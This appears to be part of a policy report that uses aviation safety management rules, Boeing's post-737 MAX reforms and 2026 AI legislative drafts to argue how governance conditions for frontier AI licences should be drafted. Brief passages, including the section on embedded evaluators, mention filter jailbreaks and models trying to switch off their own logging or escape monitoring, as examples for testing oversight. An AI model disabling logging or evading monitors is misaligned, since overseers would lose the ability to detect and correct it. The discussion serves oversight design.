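The accountable executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance and orders corrections when it falls short. The executive must also appoint enough managers to run the safety management system and report back on how well it works.

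The EU's 2012 regulation on air operations similarly requires each operator to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can pay for all its activities and carry them out lawfully. The operator must also have someone who monitors compliance and answers to the accountable manager.

The definition of an accountable executive includes control of money and staff because fixing a hazard can be expensive. Phoenix Air Group, an American operator, told the FAA that some of its fixes had cost nothing, while others had added hundreds of thousands of dollars per installation and kept each aircraft out of service for many weeks. A director of safety can recommend such a fix but usually cannot order it, whereas the accountable executive can order it and cannot excuse inaction by pointing to a budget that somebody else set.

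The definition also makes it harder to appoint a scapegoat. A company might prefer to name a vice-president for safety who has a senior title but few staff. She would fail the second and third tests, so the company would have to name someone more powerful, often the chief executive.

The accountable executive also has to keep the company profitable, so the rule makes one person responsible for both safety and revenue without resolving the conflict between them. Unlike some banking rules, Part 5 sets no personal penalty for the executive. Someone else therefore needs to challenge the executive's decisions, but the director of safety has little protection when doing so. An AI licence that adopted the accountable executive role should also keep the independent safety officer and forbid one person to hold both posts.

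### One hazard followed through the system

Part 5 divides a safety management system into safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. *Safety Management Systems*, the 2024 FAA rule that extended these systems to manufacturers and smaller operators, illustrates the process with a badly calibrated tool in an aircraft factory. The account below follows that example through the first repairs and then adds invented complications.

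The manufacturer first adopts a safety policy that sets out its safety objectives, requires employees to report hazards, and defines the behaviour that can lead to discipline. It must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so that a shift supervisor cannot accept one that only the accountable executive may accept.

A technician then uses the tool without knowing it is out of calibration. Some months later, pilots at an airline notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls and report them. The airline cannot repair the factory's tools, but Part 5 requires it to notify anyone who contributes to the safety of its flights and could address the hazard. The manufacturer must investigate the notice.

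Risk management begins with an analysis of the system in which the hazard arose, including its staff, equipment and links to other processes. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer's engineers trace flight-control problems to a miscalibrated tool. They then estimate how severe and how likely the consequences are, and conclude that the risk is unacceptable because a crash, though improbable, would kill everyone on board. They propose to recalibrate the tool, check it every month, find the aircraft it may have affected and send repair instructions to the airlines. Before adopting these controls, they must judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable.

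Assurance tests whether the controls work in practice. Suppose an auditor visits three months later and finds that the night shift has been signing for the monthly check without doing it, because the factory's only calibration rig is in use all night. Part 5 then requires the company to return to risk management. The engineers ask for a second rig and a lock that stops the tool running when its check is overdue, and the accountable executive pays for both.

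Safety promotion covers training and communication. The company explains to the technicians why the check matters, and ideally tells the pilots that their reports led to a repair. This is the cheapest part of the system and probably the easiest to neglect, but pilots who never hear back are less likely to report the next problem.

A company without such a system might still have recalibrated the tool, but it would have been less likely to discover that its fix had failed.

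### What is known about the effect on accidents

All large American airlines were required to have a safety management system acceptable to the FAA by 2018. The 2024 rule extends this requirement to about 65 manufacturers, 1,848 charter and commuter operators, and 715 air tour operators that do not also fly charters. The FAA estimated that compliance would cost $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards the companies find. It did not quantify the benefits.

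It did look through accident reports from 2015 to 2019 for cases in which a safety management system could have reduced the risk. It identified 50 with deaths or serious injuries, of which 35 involved charter and commuter operators, four involved air tours, and 11 involved problems in design or manufacturing. It conceded that the probability of preventing any of them was uncertain. This method probably overstates the rule's benefits, because investigators who already know what caused a crash can easily see which procedure might have prevented it.

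The rule does not have to prevent many accidents to be worthwhile. Charter, commuter and air tour accidents killed about 27 people a year in that period. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $12.5 million in 2022, so preventing about four deaths a year, or one in seven, would cover the FAA's estimate of the cost. Counting what companies pay for repairs would raise the break-even point, while counting injuries, wrecked aircraft and passengers on larger airlines would lower it.

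Nobody has shown that safety management systems reduce accidents. When critics asked for evidence, the FAA acknowledged "the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates". It relied partly on accounts from companies that had joined its voluntary programme. One reported that executives now heard about new safety problems sooner and that managers acted on high-risk ones within hours. Another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracks. These companies chose to join, so they may already have been more careful than others. A consultancy that supported the rule claimed that operators at the highest stage of a voluntary business-aviation standard had gone 20 years without a fatal accident, but the FAA could not confirm this.

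A study of accident rates would be unlikely to detect an effect from safety management systems even if there was one. Charter and commuter operators had about 43 accidents a year, and the FAA thought a safety management system could have helped in about seven. If the systems prevented half of those seven, the annual total would fall by about 8%. Chance alone would normally move the total by six or seven a year, so a researcher would need more than 25 years of figures from before the rule and more than 25 from after it to be reasonably sure that the fall was real.

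Other things that affect safety would also change over so long a period. Airlines buy better aircraft and install better warning equipment, and the 2010 US law that required airlines to adopt safety management systems also tightened the rules on pilots' experience. US airlines' accident record was already improving before the systems became compulsory. Incident reports are much more numerous than accidents, but they are hard to interpret because a good system encourages staff to report more. If an airline's reported incidents double, it may have become more dangerous, or its staff may be reporting incidents they previously would not have.

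Canada began requiring its large airlines to have safety management systems in 2005, which makes it an early test. Its Auditor General reported in 2012 that the transport department had completed only about two-thirds of its planned aviation inspections. The audit examined the regulator, so it does not show whether Canadian airlines became safer. Inspection frequency is another confounder, because the effects of a change in how often inspectors visit may be attributed to a company's safety management system.

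Counting the companies that have a safety management system is not enough, as a 2020 helicopter crash that killed nine people in Calabasas, California, shows. The operator had a system, but American accident investigators listed the company's failure to use and oversee it properly as a contributing factor. The FAA cites the crash in support of its rule, although the crash could equally support the view that companies can have a system without running it.

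### What Boeing had before the 737 MAX crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

When the FAA asked in 2009 whether to require safety management systems, Boeing replied that it embraced the concept but expected the actual benefits to its own safety "to be small". It wanted companies to adopt the systems voluntarily, and its main concern was that new rules might disrupt its existing safety processes. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, it pledged to implement a safety management system throughout its commercial aircraft business.

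The board was also poorly placed to oversee safety. Shareholders sued the directors after the crashes, alleging that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had received no regular reports on it. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their main claims to proceed, deciding only that these allegations, if true, could amount to a breach of the directors' duty of oversight. The parties settled for $237.5 million, so the allegations never went to trial.

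### What Boeing added, and what it achieved

Boeing made changes quickly. Congress also ordered an outside review, and the FAA appointed an expert panel, which included specialists from NASA, airlines and unions. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its findings, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, allow a comparison between the structures and what employees told the panel about them:

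| Structure | What Boeing created | What the panel found by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Aerospace Safety Committee, 2019 | The committee advised on executives' pay, but product safety made up only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus |
| Safety officer | Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, 2021 | The officer reported to the chief engineer |
| Separate supervision for staff who act for the FAA | New reporting lines, 2021 | Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
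| Confidential reporting channel | "Speak Up" portal, 2019 | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| Safety management system | Accepted by the FAA for commercial aircraft, 2020 | Boeing had concentrated on risk management, while assurance and promotion lagged behind |

The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the workforce, as Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Many employees did not know what the safety management system was for. Boeing had written its documents to match the regulators' requirements, and the panel struggled to find any that explained an ordinary employee's part in the system. Managers revised the documents constantly, and the only explanation given for one new version of the main manual was "Major Rewrite".

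Boeing measured training by counting how many people finished it, without checking what they had learned. Employees also told the panel that they doubted the system would last. They had some reason to, since the company was running it alongside its older safety processes to avoid disrupting them. In guidance for its inspectors, the FAA (2026) warns against this arrangement because a safety management system should be part of how a company already works.

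Employees' preference for telling a manager can be reasonable, because a good manager can fix a small problem quickly. But managers did not consistently enter these reports in the system, so Boeing could not reliably detect when several factories had the same problem. Managers could also end up investigating reports from their own departments while deciding the pay and promotion of the employees who made them.

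Boeing had detailed procedures for assessing decisions about its products, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. An AI developer could easily have the same gap. It might assess a new model carefully while treating its launch date, or a cut in the testing budget, as a purely commercial matter.

On 5 January 2024, before the expert panel had finished its review, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it took off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing's factory workers had removed the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and had left no record of the removal. The expert panel did not investigate the accident, but wrote that the quality problems that became public during its work had amplified its concerns.

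### Employees who act for the regulator

Over 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays them, but they must act independently of the company when they do this work.

In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of this group away from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the group an ombudsperson. The panel thought these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference but not removed them. Managers could still influence the salary of an employee they found troublesome, or how early she would be laid off. Company supervisors outside the group took part in the annual audit of how well the engineers had performed their FAA duties. Some employees reported that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or gave them new assignments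 they did not want.

The pressure sometimes came through the FAA. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf, without consulting either group. Senator Maria Cantwell said in a hearing on the panel's findings that interference was still occurring, according to her office.

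The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's administrator cut this to 90 days. By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Structures added after a failure

By 2022 Boeing had most of the structures that a frontier AI licence might require, and had created nearly all of them within about three years of the second crash. The panel's evidence does not show that these structures were useless, and the factories might have been worse without them. The panel had no comparable interviews from 2018, so it could not measure whether employees had become more willing to raise concerns. Boeing's lawyers had also briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them more cautious.

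The evidence shows that creating a structure takes much less time than getting people to use it. Boeing's board could set up a committee at a single meeting, but engineers in other states needed much longer to learn who their new supervisors were and to trust them. Three years after the change, the company's written procedures still described the old organisation.

New structures are also slow to replace lost experience. Boeing's specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, once set the standard for the industry. According to the panel, reorganisations, job cuts and a headquarters move eroded their influence, and Boeing was still rebuilding the group in 2024. This is a good argument for controlling reorganisations before an accident, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, because a safety committee formed afterwards cannot quickly rehire people who have retired.

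Boeing is a poor test of a legal mandate because Part 5 did not apply to manufacturers when the door plug blew out. Boeing ran its system under the 2015 settlement and a voluntary programme. The 2024 rule gives manufacturers that held certificates when it took effect until 28 May 2027 to implement their systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing with FAA’s Independent Expert Panel* records Cantwell's view that the industry needed a system "with teeth". The new rule may provide one, but the FAA will also have to inspect well. It accepted Boeing's system in 2020 as meeting the intent of the standards, and in 2024 the panel still doubted whether the agency could oversee such systems effectively.

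### What would carry over to AI

Safety management systems work best when companies have many incidents to learn from. AI developers have plenty of small ones, such as users getting round a filter or monitoring software flagging a model's behaviour, and a system like aviation's would suit these well. But developers have very little data on the disasters that most worry regulators.

Testing can only partly show how likely a failure is. If testers try 1,000 times to get past a filter and always fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A million similar attempts by real users could then produce about 3,000 successes. Even this estimate may be too low, because criminals will also try methods that the testers did not think of. For the worst hazards, an AI company should therefore choose its controls mainly by severity, and should not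 accept a weak control because it thinks the hazard is unlikely.

Aviation also has agreed product standards. The FAA distinguishes between Part 21 of its rules, under which a manufacturer must show that, for example, an engine is sufficiently unlikely to fail, and Part 5, under which it must manage the risks in how it designs and builds engines. A safety management system for AI would have no equivalent of Part 21 to rely on. The company would have to judge for itself how much risk was acceptable, and it could follow its process correctly every time and still approve dangerous models. The authority should at least approve the company's definition of acceptable risk, which Part 5 largely leaves to the company.

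Slow product cycles also matter to aviation's safety management systems. Manufacturers got three years to implement Part 5, and they need time for audits to reveal whether a control works. An AI developer may have replaced the model by then. The developer could shorten the cycle by checking new controls within days, since a test of a software filter can run overnight. But frequent changes to safety procedures confused Boeing's employees, and an AI company's procedures would probably change faster.

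Several parts of the aviation rules survive without much incident data, agreed standards or long product cycles:

| Aviation requirement | Use in an AI licence | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Strong | Add control of computing power and releases |
| Notice when a key post falls vacant | Strong | One day instead of 10 |
| Confidential reports, with a summary to the regulator every six months | Strong | Monthly summaries |
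| Warning other companies about a hazard | Good | Keep attack methods confidential |
| Checking whether each control works | Good for filters and monitoring, weak for rare disasters | Test within days |
| Ranking risks by likelihood and severity | Weak for rare disasters | Give more weight to severity |

The accountable executive is the aviation requirement that transfers most easily to AI, because its definition depends on who has power within the company and hardly at all on the technology. It is also more demanding than what OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed. OpenAI's framework for regulators names no individual, and the responsible officer in Anthropic's proposed law would not need to control any money.

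The definition could be hard to apply to a developer that belongs to a larger group, because its head may decide what to train while the parent company decides how many chips to buy. The regulator could then require the company to name the parent's chief executive as the accountable executive, or to give the developer's head a budget that the parent cannot cut without telling the regulator. Either would be better than accepting an executive who needs permission to spend money on safety.

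The warning to other companies might be more valuable in AI than in aviation. If one developer finds that an unusual way of phrasing requests defeats its filters, the same method may well work on its rivals' models. Aviation industry groups told the FAA that the summary of employees' reports could cost almost $100,000 a year. The FAA disputed that figure, but even that much would be trivial for a frontier AI developer.

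Inspectors should judge a safety management system by how it performs rather than by its documents, which were where Boeing looked strongest. FAA inspectors assess performance as part of their routine oversight (FAA, 2025). An AI authority could do the same by choosing ten employee reports a year at random and checking whether each one led to a changed control. If several stopped at a manager's inbox, the authority would have found a problem that the company's manuals would not show.

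A regulator short of experts may also be tempted to copy the FAA and let developers' own employees approve models on its behalf. These employees would understand the models, but the developer would set their pay and choose their next assignment. Boeing's experience suggests that the regulator should first take over decisions about these employees' salaries, promotions and layoffs, and should promise not to overrule them without hearing from them.

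## Prescribing structures or prescribing results

Aviation law uses two kinds of rule. An outcome-based rule requires a company to achieve a result but lets it choose how. For example, a manufacturer must show that dangerous engine failures are sufficiently unlikely. A prescriptive rule requires a particular structure or step. For example, every airline must have an accountable executive, however good its safety record.

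Anyone drafting governance conditions for an AI licence has to choose between prescribing structures and prescribing results, or combine the two. The choice determines what the authority has to check and how a company might get around the rule.

### One aim, drafted three ways

Suppose the aim is that somebody with authority deals with every serious safety objection before a release. A licence could pursue this through any of three rules:

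- Officer rule: "The licensee must have an independent safety officer."
- Process rule: "The licensee must have a documented process by which safety objections reach the board."
- Release rule: "The licensee must not release a model with an unresolved serious objection."

The officer rule is the most prescriptive, and the release rule comes closest to specifying a result. The process rule is in between because it requires a route to the board but lets the company design it.

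The table compares them for a developer that releases 12 models or major updates a year and whose staff record 60 objections. The effort figures are rough guesses, based on one day to check the officer's position, half a day for each of 20 sampled objections, and five days for each release.

| | Officer rule | Process rule | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | Her contract, reporting line, pay and staff | The path of 20 objections from first email to board minutes | Every release, and the evidence behind each objection to it |
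| Effort a year | 1 person-day | 10 person-days | 60 person-days |
| Skill the inspector needs | Reading contracts and interviewing people | The same, and some knowledge of how the company works | Enough machine learning to judge whether a fix works |
| Easiest evasion | Appoint someone docile | Bury the objection in the board's papers | Keep staff from making objections formal |

Checking five developers' compliance with the release rule would take 300 person-days a year, less than the work of one and a half full-time inspectors. One federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for the government's AI centre, so the choice of rule should not depend on cost. Finding inspectors who can judge a disputed test result will be much harder than funding them.

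The officer rule as drafted does almost nothing, because it does not specify who can dismiss the officer, what she may see or whom she can tell. Adding these terms would lengthen the condition from one line to several pages. The process rule has a similar weakness. A company could comply in full by putting every objection deep in the quarterly papers, where its directors might never read it.

Managers can evade the release rule too, even though it governs what the company does. A manager can call a launch a "preview", grade an objection as moderate, or mark it resolved after a small change to a filter. He can also persuade an engineer to raise her doubts informally, so that there is no formal objection. A company would always comply with the release rule if nobody there had the job of objecting.

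Giving objections more power can make people less likely to raise them. An engineer who knows that her objection will automatically delay a product worth billions may keep quiet about a doubt she would have mentioned if it only went to the board. The release rule therefore needs an officer who is expected to object, and a record of that officer's objections. The three drafts work better combined into one condition than as alternatives.

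The public wants no model to cause a disaster, but even the release rule does not specify that result. An authority can tell that it has not been met only after a disaster has happened.

### The rules already in force

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mostly uses process rules. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to defining clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", giving the responsible people enough resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's (2025) example framework, which draws on the code and SB 53, uses the same three headings.

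The code is more specific about how a company can satisfy the duty on responsibilities. It presumes that a signatory complies if it gives oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and makes the managers of the risky work responsible for its risks. The presumption also requires a senior executive who does not also run research or product development to support and monitor those managers, and someone such as a head of internal audit to provide assurance. This is very close to the three lines model. A signatory may organise itself differently, but it then loses the presumption.

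Signing the Code of Practice is optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them began only in August 2026.

California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they "institute internal governance controls", in the words of ZwillGen, a law firm. Each company chooses its own controls and is then legally bound to follow what it wrote. A developer that promised only a quarterly compliance review by its chief executive would therefore have a lighter legal duty than a rival that promised an independent officer and a board committee.

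*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach as a way to generate evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows government bodies to check their claims. The report does not treat SB 53 as the final law. This argument seems a good reason to keep technical tests out of statute, but a weaker reason to leave out governance requirements, since regulators already know a fair amount about what makes a risk officer independent.

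New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model. New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It included a limited version of the officer rule, which required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. It also included an outcome-based rule, which barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with language close to SB 53's and removed most of both requirements.

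### The drafts of 2026

The most detailed federal draft is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a US House discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties would apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their published frameworks would have to cover "implementing internal governance practices to ensure implementation of such framework". This clause is nearly identical to SB 53's and names no committee or officer.

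The draft adds a test of results, under which a developer's mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its probability and size. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $50 billion of benefits and accepts a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, so the model passes. A popular product would therefore be allowed to be more dangerous than an unpopular one. The company would also supply much of the evidence for both estimates.

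The draft relies on auditors to apply this test. It would license independent verification organisations rather than developers, and each large developer would have to hire one for twice-yearly audits. The auditors would judge the company's governance as well as its models, including "the designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. A company whose responsible executive had a title but no staff could expect a bad report. This prescribes a structure indirectly, and it may work better than only requiring companies to appoint an officer, because the auditor has to check whether the officer has any power.

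The government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. This gives auditors a reason to be strict, but they also have a reason to please developers, who choose which licensed auditor to hire. In any given year, a disaster is much less likely than a contract renewal. The framework and disclosure duties would lapse three years after enactment.

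In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. The group says the purpose is direct accountability, so this officer resembles aviation's accountable executive more than an independent critic. The federal government would set minimum standards for every framework and never lower the margin of safety from one review to the next.

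ARI separates two tasks that inspectors often merge. Compliance assurance means checking whether the developer follows its framework, which a private verifier may eventually help to do. Adequacy assurance means judging whether the framework is good enough, which only the government may do. A standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each company's safety practices. This would suit governance conditions well, because examiners who visit every week are more likely to notice if, for example, the safety officer stops attending release meetings.

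The blueprint also contains something close to the release rule. ARI suggests that the developer should halt further development or deployment when there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, until the dispute is resolved. It does not say who can raise such a dispute. If anyone could, a rival could stop a launch by publishing a critical blog post, so a licence would have to limit that right to people such as the safety officer, the board committee and the examiners.

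Anthropic's position has shifted from structure towards testing. Its 2025 proposal would have required developers to identify a responsible corporate officer. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, centres on testing the most capable models for catastrophic risks, engaging external evaluators, disclosing results and incidents, and holding developers accountable to government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is advancing so fast.

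OpenAI published its federal blueprint on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's (2026) commentary on it, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Obernolte's separate FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and California's recommendations of 18 November are more general, at least as lawyers and reporters have summarised them. The Act mentions strong corporate governance and the recommendations mention ongoing oversight, but neither lists required posts.

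| Rule or draft | What it asks for inside the company | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Clear responsibilities, resources and a healthy risk culture | Process, with a model structure that earns a presumption of compliance |
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it | An account of the governance the company has chosen | Process of the company's own design |
| Great American AI Act | The same, with auditors who judge whether senior staff have real authority | Process, plus a test of results |
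| ARI's blueprint | A named officer | Structure, plus federal standards |
| Amodei's principles | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Structure, plus limits on what the company may do |

None of these drafts had become federal law by the start of December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. They would still need around 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

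### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's principles of 30 November include embedded evaluators, a structure that the older industries have only in part. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside the company, independently judges whether its safety practices and risk controls are adequate, and verifies that they work as the company describes. All frontier companies would have to grant these evaluators "roughly employee-like access", according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Bank examiners with desks inside large banks are the nearest equivalent, but they work for the regulator.

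Under all three drafts above, an inspector who reads the log of objections cannot see the ones that nobody logged. Embedded evaluators might hear about those in everyday conversation with the engineers.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too little access, too few resources, or little influence on decisions through their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring catches at least 95% of a model's attempts to switch off its own logging. Evaluators could stage 200 such attempts. If the monitoring caught only 170, or 85%, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's assessors, so it has an interest in the practice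 succeeding, but it also has unusually direct knowledge of how access can fall short.

Experience so far suggests that companies narrow assessors' access once they have to grant it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting the weaker White House Accord. The likely motive is that full access is expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing to hide about safety, because, as Mowshowitz concedes, it still has trade secrets. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) raises similar doubts about Anthropic, asking whether its approach will create meaningful oversight.

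A licence could give the evaluator the same access as the company's safety officer to files, meetings and engineers, apart from listed exceptions such as the model weights. The exceptions could follow the Great American AI Act, under which auditors could demand unredacted records, personnel and systems. The company could impose only security limits narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets, and the auditors' report would have to describe every material limit. The regulator could then investigate further if, for example, a company had barred auditors from the monitoring team.

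### The waiting period and the limit on capabilities

Amodei also wants a rule that directly controls the speed of development. For a fixed time after finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a competent authority could extend considerably, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

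A mandatory waiting period is a prescriptive rule about an activity, and it leaves the company's organisation alone. It helps governance by giving the organisation time to work. The escalation procedure sketched earlier for a disputed release takes nine working days. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait contains ten working days, so it would leave almost no time for an outside evaluator to repeat a test. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave plenty of time, but it would also take up 55% to 82% of the roughly 110 days between major models. That would noticeably slow development and give companies a strong incentive to find exceptions.

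The obvious loopholes are in the definitions. A company could say that its new model's capabilities are not "significantly" greater, or that engineers are using it for routine software and any gains in training efficiency are incidental. An inspector could check the model's usage logs fairly easily, but she would then have to decide whether work such as a week spent speeding up the data pipeline, which probably did enhance a future model, should count as having done so.

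Amodei's fifth principle is the closest to an outcome-based rule. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities exceed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company with every required governance structure could still lose permission to continue. Such a power needs published criteria. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria, and Stanton quotes Amodei's call for a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

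Representative Casar thinks all of this is too weak, because it slows the development of superintelligence without forbidding it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports his reply that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Governance conditions would still be needed under a ban, because someone inside each company would have to notice that a model was approaching the limit and have the power to stop its development.

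### When regulators should mandate planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard theory of how to choose between kinds of rule. A regulator can intervene at three stages of a company's work. It can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter. It can limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can make the company study where its smoke comes from and write a plan to reduce it.

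The choice of rule depends on whether the companies are alike and whether the regulator can easily measure results. If companies are alike, the regulator can require one technology that suits them all. If results are easy to measure, a limit lets each company find its own cheapest solution. Requiring companies to plan how they will control their own hazards makes most sense when companies differ and results are hard to measure, as in food processing. An inspector cannot see most bacteria, and a fish plant has different hazards from a meat plant, so American regulators require each plant to identify where contamination could occur and control those points.

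Frontier AI seems to belong with food, at least for its worst hazards. Suppose a licence tolerates a 0.1% chance a year that a developer's models cause a catastrophe, and five developers operate for ten years. If all five meet the standard, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe occurs. If all five are ten times as dangerous as the standard allows, the chance is still 61%. The authority would learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe, and it could hardly treat the first catastrophe as an ordinary breach.

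Smaller results, such as how often a filter fails under attack or how quickly monitoring detects an escape, are easier to measure, so an authority can set limits on them. Companies would then have an incentive to train for the test, which is a reason to change the attacks regularly.

An officer rule resembles a planning rule because it concerns management, but it works like a technology requirement because every company must create the same post. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this makes sense only if companies are alike. Developers differ greatly in ownership. Anthropic has its trust, while Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company. But at each developer some managers want to release a model and others might want to stop them, and that is the similarity that matters for a rule about objections.

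### What happened when states made factories plan

The best-known test of planning rules concerns toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states required manufacturing plants to review their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. The states mostly did not dictate what the plans should contain, and plants generally did not have to carry them out. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used data from about 31,000 plants to compare toxic releases in states with and without these laws, before and after the laws took effect.

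Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and they were more likely to change their production to create less waste. This is a large effect for a rule that mainly requires a document, but it lasted only about six years. One explanation is that planning helps a plant find cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or buying a less toxic solvent, and the plant eventually runs out of them.

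These measurements rely on plants reporting their own releases, and a plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts could come from plants falling below the threshold, which need not mean that they polluted less. A frontier developer could similarly reduce its recorded objections by raising the threshold for recording them.

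The incentives also differ. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, so its manager may welcome a plan for doing so. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability mainly gains a reason to delay a profitable product. Bennear's result therefore supports requiring AI companies to look for hazards, since they will probably find some that are cheap to fix. It gives much less reason to expect them to act on expensive ones without a further rule. The fading effect also suggests that the authority should make companies renew their plans and raise the standard over time, as ARI proposes.

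### Principles, and the British banks before 2008

A regulator that wants flexibility can also write general principles. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, had 11 of them. One required a firm to "take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively". This requirement covers nearly everything a governance condition might contain, including structures not yet invented, but it gives a firm very little idea of what to do.

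The legal scholar Julia Black described the weaknesses of this approach in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Principles can build trust between a regulator and the firms it regulates, but they work well only if some trust already exists. Principles must also be enforced to be credible, yet firms that fear punishment for misreading a vague principle will ask for detailed rules, which remove the flexibility that justified using principles.

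Principles-based regulation fared badly in British banking. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended heavily on short-term borrowing from the markets, suffered a run in September 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) found in its own review that it had supervised the bank poorly and had planned a full assessment only every three years. In 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

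Detailed rules might not have saved the banks, since American regulators relied more on them and American banks failed too. The FSA's principle on risk management would have allowed it to challenge Northern Rock's funding if its supervisors had visited more often and been willing to object. A vague rule leaves the supervisor to work out what each firm must do, and the FSA did not do that work.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. It argues that governments should begin with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. It adds that the regime should probably become more rule-based as knowledge improves. These recommendations assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed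 to improve those practices.

These assumptions fit technical safeguards much better than governance. Nobody knows the best way to test whether a model is deceiving its developers, so a rule requiring one particular test would soon be obsolete. But risk officers, internal auditors and protected reporting lines are long established, and their weaknesses are fairly well understood. Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks supports this distinction, as the best existing commitments covered far more of good practice in governance than in risk analysis. An authority could therefore begin with rules on governance while using principles for technical matters.

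### How far to prescribe

The strongest reason for prescribing structures remains that nobody can measure the result in time. There are two serious reasons for restraint.

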